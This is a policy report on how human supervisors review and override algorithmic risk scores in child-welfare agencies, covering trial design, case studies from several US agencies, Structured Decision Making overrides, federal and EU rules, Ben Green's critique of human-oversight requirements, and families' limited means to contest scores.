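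One remedy is to also randomise the share of flagged cases each supervisor receives. Another is to have supervisors work some weeks with the rule and some without it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls this a crossover design, as distinct from an interleaved design, which randomises each task. A crossover reduces the mixing of flagged and unflagged cases, though habits may carry over from one period to the next.

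The trial should also record how staff used the flag. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which concerns college advising, recommends keeping the algorithm's outputs with descriptions of how advisers used them, and suggests randomly assigning cases to advisers to separate the effect of their judgment from that of the tool. Allegheny's screeners already rate each family's risk and safety before the score appears, which is a useful starting point. If the flag raised screen-ins as much for families rated safe as for those rated at risk, supervisors would appear to be following it regardless of what the screener had found. That might still be right for some families, so the county would need to check whether the additional investigations found families who needed services, and whether fewer children were later injured.

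If the flag raised screen-ins by 20 percentage points, a trial could detect the effect quickly, with a few hundred referrals. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in injuries as large as the one estimated in Colorado, it would need roughly 11,500 children, assuming injuries vary as much as they did there. Allegheny's protocol covered about 5,200 child cases in the year from October 2019, so reaching that number would take more than two years. The trial would probably need even more children, because the flag seems to change the decision for only about one flagged child in five, which dilutes any benefit when results are averaged across everyone in the trial.

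The county would find it hard to defend withholding the screen-in default from a family with a score of 20, even though a supervisor could still send an investigator. Starting with scores of 17, 18 and 19 would be easier. The county's evidence on child deaths shows little difference between a cut-off of 18 and one of 17 or 19, so nobody yet knows which families in that range are better off with the default.

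## Score-triggered review in other agencies, and what official rules require

Under Allegheny's rule, a supervisor checks a score before an investigation begins. Several other agencies have instead used scores to choose which caseworkers' investigations a more senior person should check. The flag only brings closer supervision of an investigation already under way, so the reviewer has no default decision to override. A wrong flag subjects the family to additional scrutiny rather than a first visit, although that scrutiny can also lead to a removal.

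| System | What triggers review | Who reviews | What the reviewer can change | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City severe-harm model | High score on an open case | Senior specialists | Steps the investigators must take | City has not studied the effect |
| Los Angeles, Enhanced Support | Top 10% score and a child aged 10 or younger | The investigator's supervisor | Contacts and services during the investigation | 23% fewer deaths and near-deaths, according to the developers |
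| Los Angeles, Enhanced Referral Review | Score in the bottom half, plus other conditions | Staff in the local office | Whether the investigation goes ahead | Three months of monitoring planned from May 2026 |
| Rapid Safety Feedback | High score on an open investigation | Quality-assurance reviewers | Coaching and follow-up tasks for staff | No fall in severe maltreatment in one state |
| Oregon screening tool | Nothing; staff saw scores for almost every child | The hotline screener | The screening decision | State dropped it in June 2022 |

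### Senior review in New York City

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) built its model in-house and launched it in 2018. According to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), the model uses 279 variables to find cases that resemble those from 2013 and 2014 in which a child suffered severe harm. ACS opens tens of thousands of investigations a year and uses the score to choose which cases get a "quality assurance" review, because it can review only 200 or 300 a month. A senior specialist may then call a meeting with the investigators and direct them to interview relatives, refer the family to services, or consult the agency's lawyers and clinical experts.

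The New York model predicts severe harm directly, which avoids using a court's decision as a stand-in, but severe harm is so rare that most flags are wrong. ACS's internal auditors acknowledged that predictions about hundreds of cases are "more likely to be incorrect than correct," but also found the model more accurate than criteria the agency had used before, such as having a child under one. Both findings can be true. If one investigation in 200 ended in severe harm, and flagged cases were ten times as likely as average to do so, 19 of every 20 flags would be wrong, yet reviewers would find ten times as many severe cases as they would by choosing the same number at random.

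ACS has not studied whether the review changes how cases end, and its spokesperson told The Markup that designing such an experiment was not feasible. That is hard to accept, because researchers could compare cases just above the cut-off, which get a senior reviewer, with those just below it. Referrals on either side of Allegheny's threshold of 18 allow a similar comparison. Severe harm may be too rare to measure this way, but researchers could count home visits, removals and later reports.

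ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the algorithm has flagged a case. Withholding this information may keep a high score from influencing the caseworker's view of the family. But it also prevents the caseworker, who knows the family best, from warning the reviewer that the score may be based on an outdated record.

### Reviews at both ends of the scale in Los Angeles

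Los Angeles County calculates its score after the hotline has decided to investigate. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, like Allegheny's, predicts placement within two years. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also helped build the AFST.

Since August 2021, investigations in participating offices have been labeled "Enhanced Support" if their score is in the top tenth and they involve a child aged 10 or younger. Supervisors are asked to follow these investigations more closely and make sure that the families get the services they need. *Risk Stratification Pilot Implementation Monitoring* (Kalisher and Abendroth, 2022) reports that the pilot added a flag to an existing list of open referrals and gave supervisors a new data summary.

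In the developers' tests, 57 percent of children who scored in the top tenth entered foster care within two years, compared with 8 percent of the other children investigated. There was an 83 percent chance that the model gave a child who later entered foster care a higher score than one who did not. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues misreport this figure as the share of test cases the model classified correctly. The 76 percent reported for Allegheny's model is the same kind of measure.

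Los Angeles County DCFS announced improved safety in *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* (2024). Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues report a statistically significant 23 percent reduction in deaths and near-deaths after these investigations, compared with similar ones in other offices. Families in the pilot offices also received more staff contacts on average, so the review may have helped by increasing contact.

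The developers do not give the number of deaths and near-deaths behind the 23 percent drop. By the usual standard, a drop of that size is statistically significant only if the pilot offices had at least about 55 such cases. At the county's 2025 volume, three average offices would handle roughly 470 top-scoring investigations a year. Fifty-five deaths and near-deaths would be surprisingly many among so few families, unless the evaluators followed them for many years or defined near-death broadly. The offices may also have differed in other ways. The result is promising, but it needs a full account from researchers who did not build the model.

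That will soon be harder to produce. The county extended the pilot to more offices in 2025 and 2026, adding the last of the 19 in June 2026. Once every office uses the label, evaluators will have no offices without it for comparison.

The second use of the score, Enhanced Referral Review, began in July 2025 in three offices. It flags investigations that staff might safely close before visiting the family. To be flagged, an investigation must score in the bottom half, the hotline must have allowed five days for a response, and the referral must not include certain serious allegations, such as sexual or physical abuse, or a family history of confirmed maltreatment. Of 2,005 investigations in five months, 1,167 scored in the bottom half, but the other conditions reduced the number flagged to 378.

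Staff read the hotline's notes and decide whether to discuss the flag. If so, they check records, and in two offices they call people who know the family. Those present then decide by consensus whether to close the referral, close it and connect the family with services, or continue the investigation.

This looks like Allegheny's low-risk protocol, but in Los Angeles the investigation continues unless staff act to stop it. Staff who close it must record a reason, which someone can check if they approved a bad flag.

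Interviews from October 2025 suggest that staff reject some flags. Interviewees at all three offices said the software sometimes flagged neglect referrals in which the caller had described something that clearly needed an investigation. These referrals scored low because the agency had little history with the family. Allegheny's staff described the same weakness. Staff at these three offices caught it by reading the caller's account, but the interviews do not show how often they missed it.

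Practical details also affected how carefully staff could check. The email about a flag arrived the day after the referral, when an investigator might already have contacted the family. Workers who prepared a case for closure could go straight back into the rotation for new assignments, so they had little reason to take part. One office began giving them credit for the work and had supervisors screen the cases first, so that workers would not close referrals just to earn the credit.

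The county also reviewed 40 referrals involving Black children that the hotline had screened in despite low scores, and in which investigators had confirmed no allegation and opened no case. The reviewers considered these referrals appropriate to screen in because many of the families needed follow-up and services, although investigations like these seem likely to include needless ones. The reviewers may have been right, particularly as many of the referrals involved domestic violence, but agency reviewers may also hesitate to conclude that colleagues should have left a family alone.

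Los Angeles County planned to collect the outcome of every flag in the new low-risk reviews for three months, including the reason when staff reject one, and to track later referrals. Because the data would cover both accepted and rejected flags, the county could see whether its staff can tell good flags from bad ones.

### Rapid Safety Feedback

Eckerd, a non-profit child-welfare provider, developed Rapid Safety Feedback in Hillsborough County, Florida. A predictive model selected open cases, and experienced reviewers compared the caseworker's practice with practices linked to better safety. Lindert (2016), testifying to Congress on Eckerd's behalf, said that reviewers coached frontline staff when they found a problem and tracked the agreed actions until staff completed them. This process is much more demanding than asking a supervisor to approve or reject a flag.

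Lindert reported that no child in the population Eckerd served had died from maltreatment in the three years after the program began. Deaths are too rare for this to show much about the program's effect. A county that normally averaged one such death a year would have about a 5 percent chance of going three years without one. If several counties were trying different programs, the chance that at least one would have no deaths would be higher, and people would hear most about that county.

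Illinois adopted the program but dropped it in December 2017. The head of its child-welfare agency said the program "didn't seem to be predicting much," according to the Associated Press (2017). The Chronicle of Social Change, summarising an investigation by the *Chicago Tribune*, reported that the software had given more than 4,000 children at least a 90 percent probability of death or injury, but that several children who later died had not been rated high-risk. The alerts alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers.

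Taken literally, those percentages meant that some 3,700 of 4,100 children would die or be injured. Eckerd Connects, as the developer was by then called, replied that the score measured how closely a child's case resembled past cases of severe harm. It said it had corrected the confusing wording on the state's screen. It also blamed errors in the state's data and pointed out that the 4,100 were less than 3 percent of the cases it had analysed.

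The explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because a reviewer needs to know what a score means to judge whether it is wrong. Eckerd had advised giving the scores to experienced professionals trained in its method rather than to frontline caseworkers. If caseworkers were receiving the alerts, Illinois had the predictions without the review that was supposed to accompany them.

A later study, *Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process* (2022), is better evidence about the full program. It followed children in one state whom the model had identified as high-risk, and compared those whose cases received the additional review with those who received the usual care. The review did not reduce severe maltreatment over the next 12 months; the odds were slightly higher with it (odds ratio 1.05). The study was not a randomised trial, and reviewers may have received the more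 worrying cases, which would hide some benefit.

The researchers suggest that a better investigation may not affect what happens in a family as much as a year later. But a review meant to prevent serious harm has to affect what happens at some point. Los Angeles and Rapid Safety Feedback both added supervision to high-scoring investigations. One reported a large benefit and the other showed none, so using a model to direct more senior attention to certain cases does not reliably protect children.

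### Oregon's scores without a default

Oregon based its Safety at Screening Tool on the AFST but made its scores less binding. As Oregon DHS, the state's human-services department, described the design in 2019, the screener saw two scores from 1 to 4 for each child on a referral who was not already in care. One estimated the chance of removal if the state investigated, and the other estimated the chance of a later investigation if it did not. Screeners had to affirm that they had reviewed the scores before deciding, but a score of 4 did not require an investigation.

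The requirement put the score in front of the screener but did not ensure that she considered it. She had to make the same affirmation whether she agreed with a high score, rejected it or ignored it.

Oregon had good reason to want help with screening. A child was removed within two years after 13 percent of the reports it investigated and 8 percent of those it closed. The department also adjusted the thresholds for different racial and ethnic groups to make the model's error rates more similar. This correction was made before anyone saw the scores, so it did not depend on screeners noticing a biased one.

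Oregon introduced the tool while it was merging its local hotlines into one and hiring about 70 percent of the new hotline's staff from outside child welfare. Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief* listed the improvements the department expected by the end of 2019 and said it might be difficult to separate the effect of any one change.

Oregon stopped using the tool at the end of June 2022. *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) cites an internal email saying the change would reduce disparities in which families the state investigated. A spokesman said the tool could not be used with the state's new screening process, but would not explain the decision further or describe the disparities. The decision is therefore not evidence that screeners had followed bad scores or ignored good ones.

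Oregon has another check that does not depend on a score. Under the Oregon Administrative Rules in force in March 2024, a supervisor must review every report that a screener closes, and must do so within 10 days of the report's arrival. A falsely low score can exempt a family from Allegheny's requirement for a written reason, but not from this review. However, reviewing every closed report takes a lot of staff time, and a supervisor with a long list may approve closures as mechanically as she might approve flags.

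### Overrides in Structured Decision Making

Oregon replaced its algorithm with Structured Decision Making (SDM), an older set of tools that many agencies use. A worker answers fixed questions about the family, and some of the tools convert the answers into points. Agencies can read every question and see how many points each answer adds, which is much harder with a model that uses hundreds of variables.

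SDM has two kinds of override, a term that here covers changes to the tool's rating or recommendation, not only closing a flagged referral. A policy override applies automatically when a listed fact is present. A discretionary override lets the worker disagree with the tool for reasons not on the list, usually with a supervisor's approval.

South Australia's manual, written by NCCD (2021), the American non-profit then responsible for SDM, includes a risk assessment in which the worker scores neglect and abuse separately. The higher score sets the rating: low up to 1, moderate from 2 to 4, and high from 5. Four conditions make the rating high whatever the score, including a non-accidental injury to a child under three and an earlier death of a child from abuse. The worker can also change the rating by one level for other reasons, but must explain why.

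A family with no agency history may score 0 on both scales even though someone has deliberately injured their two-year-old. The policy override then raises the rating from low to high, even if the worker doesn't notice that the score is too low. Allegheny's high-risk protocol has no list of conditions that trigger an override, though such a list can cover only the dangers its designers thought of.

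Evident Change (2022), NCCD's successor, lists the permitted overrides for hotline decisions in Oregon's manual. One lets staff assign a report that contains no allegation of abuse if a tribe or the police request it. If no override applies, the decision must match the recommendation. This rule makes decisions more consistent but leaves staff less room to consider unusual facts, such as the absence of a father whose record raised the risk.

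Workers have rarely changed the SDM risk rating where researchers have counted the changes. Johnson's *The Validity and Utility of the California Family Risk Assessment under Practice Conditions in the Field* (2011) followed 7,685 reports in five California counties for two years. Workers changed the rating in 114 cases, or 1.5 percent. In those cases, the original rating predicted later maltreatment better than chance, but the workers' revised ratings did not.

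That is the most direct evidence here against human correction, but it covers only 114 cases, and services that followed a higher rating could have prevented the maltreatment the worker expected. Allegheny's override rates were 39 percent under the old label and roughly 18 percent under the later protocol, but they are not comparable with the 1.5 percent because changing a rating is different from closing a referral. A California worker who disagreed with a rating could also leave it alone and choose a different service, or answer a borderline question differently, and neither would count as an override.

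Australian evidence is more recent and covers a far larger group. Jenkins and Tilbury (2024), in *An evaluation of the racial equity of the actuarial Family risk assessment*, studied 17,851 children whom the state of Queensland investigated in 2018. Workers had to complete the SDM risk assessment but could depart from its recommendation. The researchers counted a prediction as right if it matched whether the agency investigated the child again within 12 months:

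| Share rated high-risk | Indigenous children | Non-Indigenous children |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated again within 12 months | 61% | 41% |
| Not investigated again | 48.9% | 31.7% |

The tool was poor at distinguishing children who would be investigated again from those who would not, in both groups. It wrongly rated as high-risk almost half of the Indigenous children who were not investigated again, and it missed 59 percent of the non-Indigenous children who were. Workers had many errors to correct, and the state had told them to consider the effects of colonisation and disadvantage when they used the tool. But Jenkins and Tilbury found that workers' discretion did not reduce the inequity.

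One reason may be that the instruction was hard to apply. The tool adds points for facts such as an earlier investigation because they are statistically associated with another investigation. It doesn't distinguish repeated violence in a family from repeated surveillance of it, so a worker told to allow for unfair surveillance has no way to tell how many points to subtract.

The measure may also reflect surveillance, since an agency that watches Indigenous families more closely will investigate more of them again. A worker whose intervention prevents a second investigation will also seem to have raised a false alarm.

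Jenkins and Tilbury also doubt that discretion helped in Allegheny, partly because Cheng and colleagues had found staff less accurate than the score alone. The later re-analysis reversed that finding, so the finding no longer supports their doubt. Their own Queensland data are better evidence that permission to disagree is not enough.

### What official rules ask of the human check

American federal guidance treats staff oversight and an appeal by the person affected as separate protections, though agencies often treat them as one. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It covers "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and provide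 suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

The memorandum governs federal agencies, so it does not bind a county hotline. If it did apply, Allegheny's override would count towards human oversight but would not give a family an appeal, because the supervisor decides before the family hears about the referral.

Grant conditions could impose similar requirements on states and counties. In 2026, the federal government proposed supporting statewide demonstrations of predictive analytics in child welfare, with applications due in July, according to 17sog (2026), a newsletter critical of these tools. If each grant required the agency to record what staff did with every flag and to keep a comparison group, the demonstrations could provide evidence that New York's eight years of use have not.

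Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias and decide in a particular case to disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

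Allegheny's arrangement would fit these requirements poorly. A notice that does not show the score is hard to interpret, and supervisors who worry about monthly discussions of their overrides may not feel free to use their authority.

It is doubtful that the Act would cover such a tool in Europe. Its list of high-risk uses does not name child-protection screening. One entry covers public authorities that use AI to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. That might include a tool that decided which families qualified for support, but probably not a hotline score, because a decision to investigate a family is not a decision about eligibility. Another covers tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a crime victim, but only when the police or someone acting for them uses the tool.

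The distinction affects what families can find out. Once the Act's high-risk duties take effect, organisations that use a listed system to help make decisions about people will have to tell those people. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision will have a right to an explanation of the system's part in it. A parent could therefore have more right to learn about an algorithm that led to a cut in her housing benefit than about one that led to an investigator visiting her home.

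### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Article 14 requires that people be able to reject a bad output, but a law cannot ensure that they will recognise one. Ben Green, an American scholar of algorithms in government, built a wider criticism on this gap in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from different countries. His argument can be set out in five steps:

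1. Governments want to use algorithms in important decisions, although the algorithms make mistakes and cannot consider every relevant fact.
2. Policies respond by requiring a person to oversee the algorithm, on the assumption that she will catch its mistakes and supply the missing judgment.
3. Research shows that people usually cannot do this reliably. They defer to bad advice, reject good advice, and may respond to the same advice differently depending on a person's race.
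4. The requirement therefore doesn't provide the protection it promises.
5. It still makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use, and it shifts blame from the officials who chose the tool to the worker who failed to correct it.

Green argues that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve that case before the agency adopts the algorithm. He does not conclude that governments should remove the worker and let the algorithm decide.

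The third step is the easiest to challenge, because oversight varies so much between settings. Allegheny's staff still investigated many families whose scores were too low, and the Colorado researchers estimated that children did no worse under teams with a score than under the score alone. People can sometimes improve decisions a good deal when they have facts the model lacks and enough time to consider them.

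But this reply covers only part of the task. Allegheny's staff compensated less for scores that were too high, and there is little evidence that supervisors could pick out wrong flags. The California and Queensland results are worse. Green's claim is too broad if it means that people cannot correct algorithms, but the evidence supports it well if it means that an agency cannot assume they will.

Defenders of oversight can also argue that an unreliable human check may still be worth having, since a perfect one is rarely available. Without an override, a flagged family would get an investigator even when the supervisor knew that the score rested on a mistake. Green could accept this, since his proposal would not abolish overrides. He objects to officials treating the existence of an override as proof that a tool is safe.

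Officials sometimes argue this way. When researchers reported in 2022 that Allegheny's tool had recommended mandatory investigations for a larger share of Black children than white children, the county called the research hypothetical and said staff could always override the tool, according to the Associated Press' *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. In New York, ACS maintains that its algorithms need no public oversight because they only choose cases for staff to review, according to an essay critical of the agency on the news site Defector. The city had expanded from one algorithm to six without studying what the review by senior staff achieves, which is very close to Green's fifth step.

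Agencies in Illinois and Oregon dropped their tools even though people had remained in charge of the decisions, so a human check does not protect a tool from criticism indefinitely. But both agencies had already used the tools on real families, and journalists had a large part in exposing problems with such tools. Green wants agencies to produce the evidence before they use a tool.

His remedy is stronger than his diagnosis because it doesn't assume that oversight always fails. If an agency's supervisors can recognise wrong flags, the agency should be able to show it, for example by running a trial or testing how supervisors respond to known errors. But gathering this evidence would delay the use of the score. If the score would protect children, as the Colorado trial suggests one may, some of them would go without that protection in the meantime.

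### What a family can do

The agency decides whether to override, and a family can't ask it to. Suppose a mother's household scores 18 because of the jail record of a former partner who moved out three years ago. She is the person most likely to know that the record no longer matters. But the supervisor makes the override decision before anyone contacts her, and she learns about the referral when an investigator arrives.

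The Associated Press reported that families in Allegheny County and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores. Robin Frank, a lawyer who represents parents in Pittsburgh, argued that families should have all the information in their file. In New York, a lawyer at Brooklyn Defender Services told The Markup that the documents her office receives from ACS contain no indication that the agency used an algorithm.

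A family can still contest what it can see. It can tell the investigator that the partner has left, dispute the allegation, and oppose a removal in court. These options protect the family, especially against removal, but they do not test whether the agency should have begun the investigation. Success in court also comes long after the visit to the school.

A judge who sees a score of 20 might give it more weight than the evidence about the child, so agencies have a reason to keep the score out of court. *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making* (Trail, 2024) notes that only agency employees had used such models so far. Without showing the judge the score, an agency could still tell the parents after the screening decision that it had used a risk model, list the main records the model had counted, and correct any that were wrong. Corrections would not undo the first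 investigation, but they could prevent a second one based on the same mistake. The agency would have to withhold anything that could identify the caller.

The Markup reported in 2025 that civil-rights lawyers in New York supported a proposed Digital Fairness Act, which would go further by requiring state agencies to tell people when they had used an automated tool and let them contest the decision. That right would help most if someone outside the screening team heard the complaint, because otherwise a supervisor who had approved a flag would be reviewing her own decision.

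Parents can also complain to the federal government that a tool discriminates. People filed disability complaints about the AFST in 2022, and in January 2023 the Associated Press reported that civil-rights lawyers at the US Justice Department were examining it. An obvious basis for complaint is the model's use of public mental-health and addiction records, which the ACLU's auditors found could raise a family's score by up to three points. The county could answer that those records help predict danger and that a supervisor can disregard them. More than three years later, 17sog found no public announcement of a finding, a settlement or a decision to close the matter.
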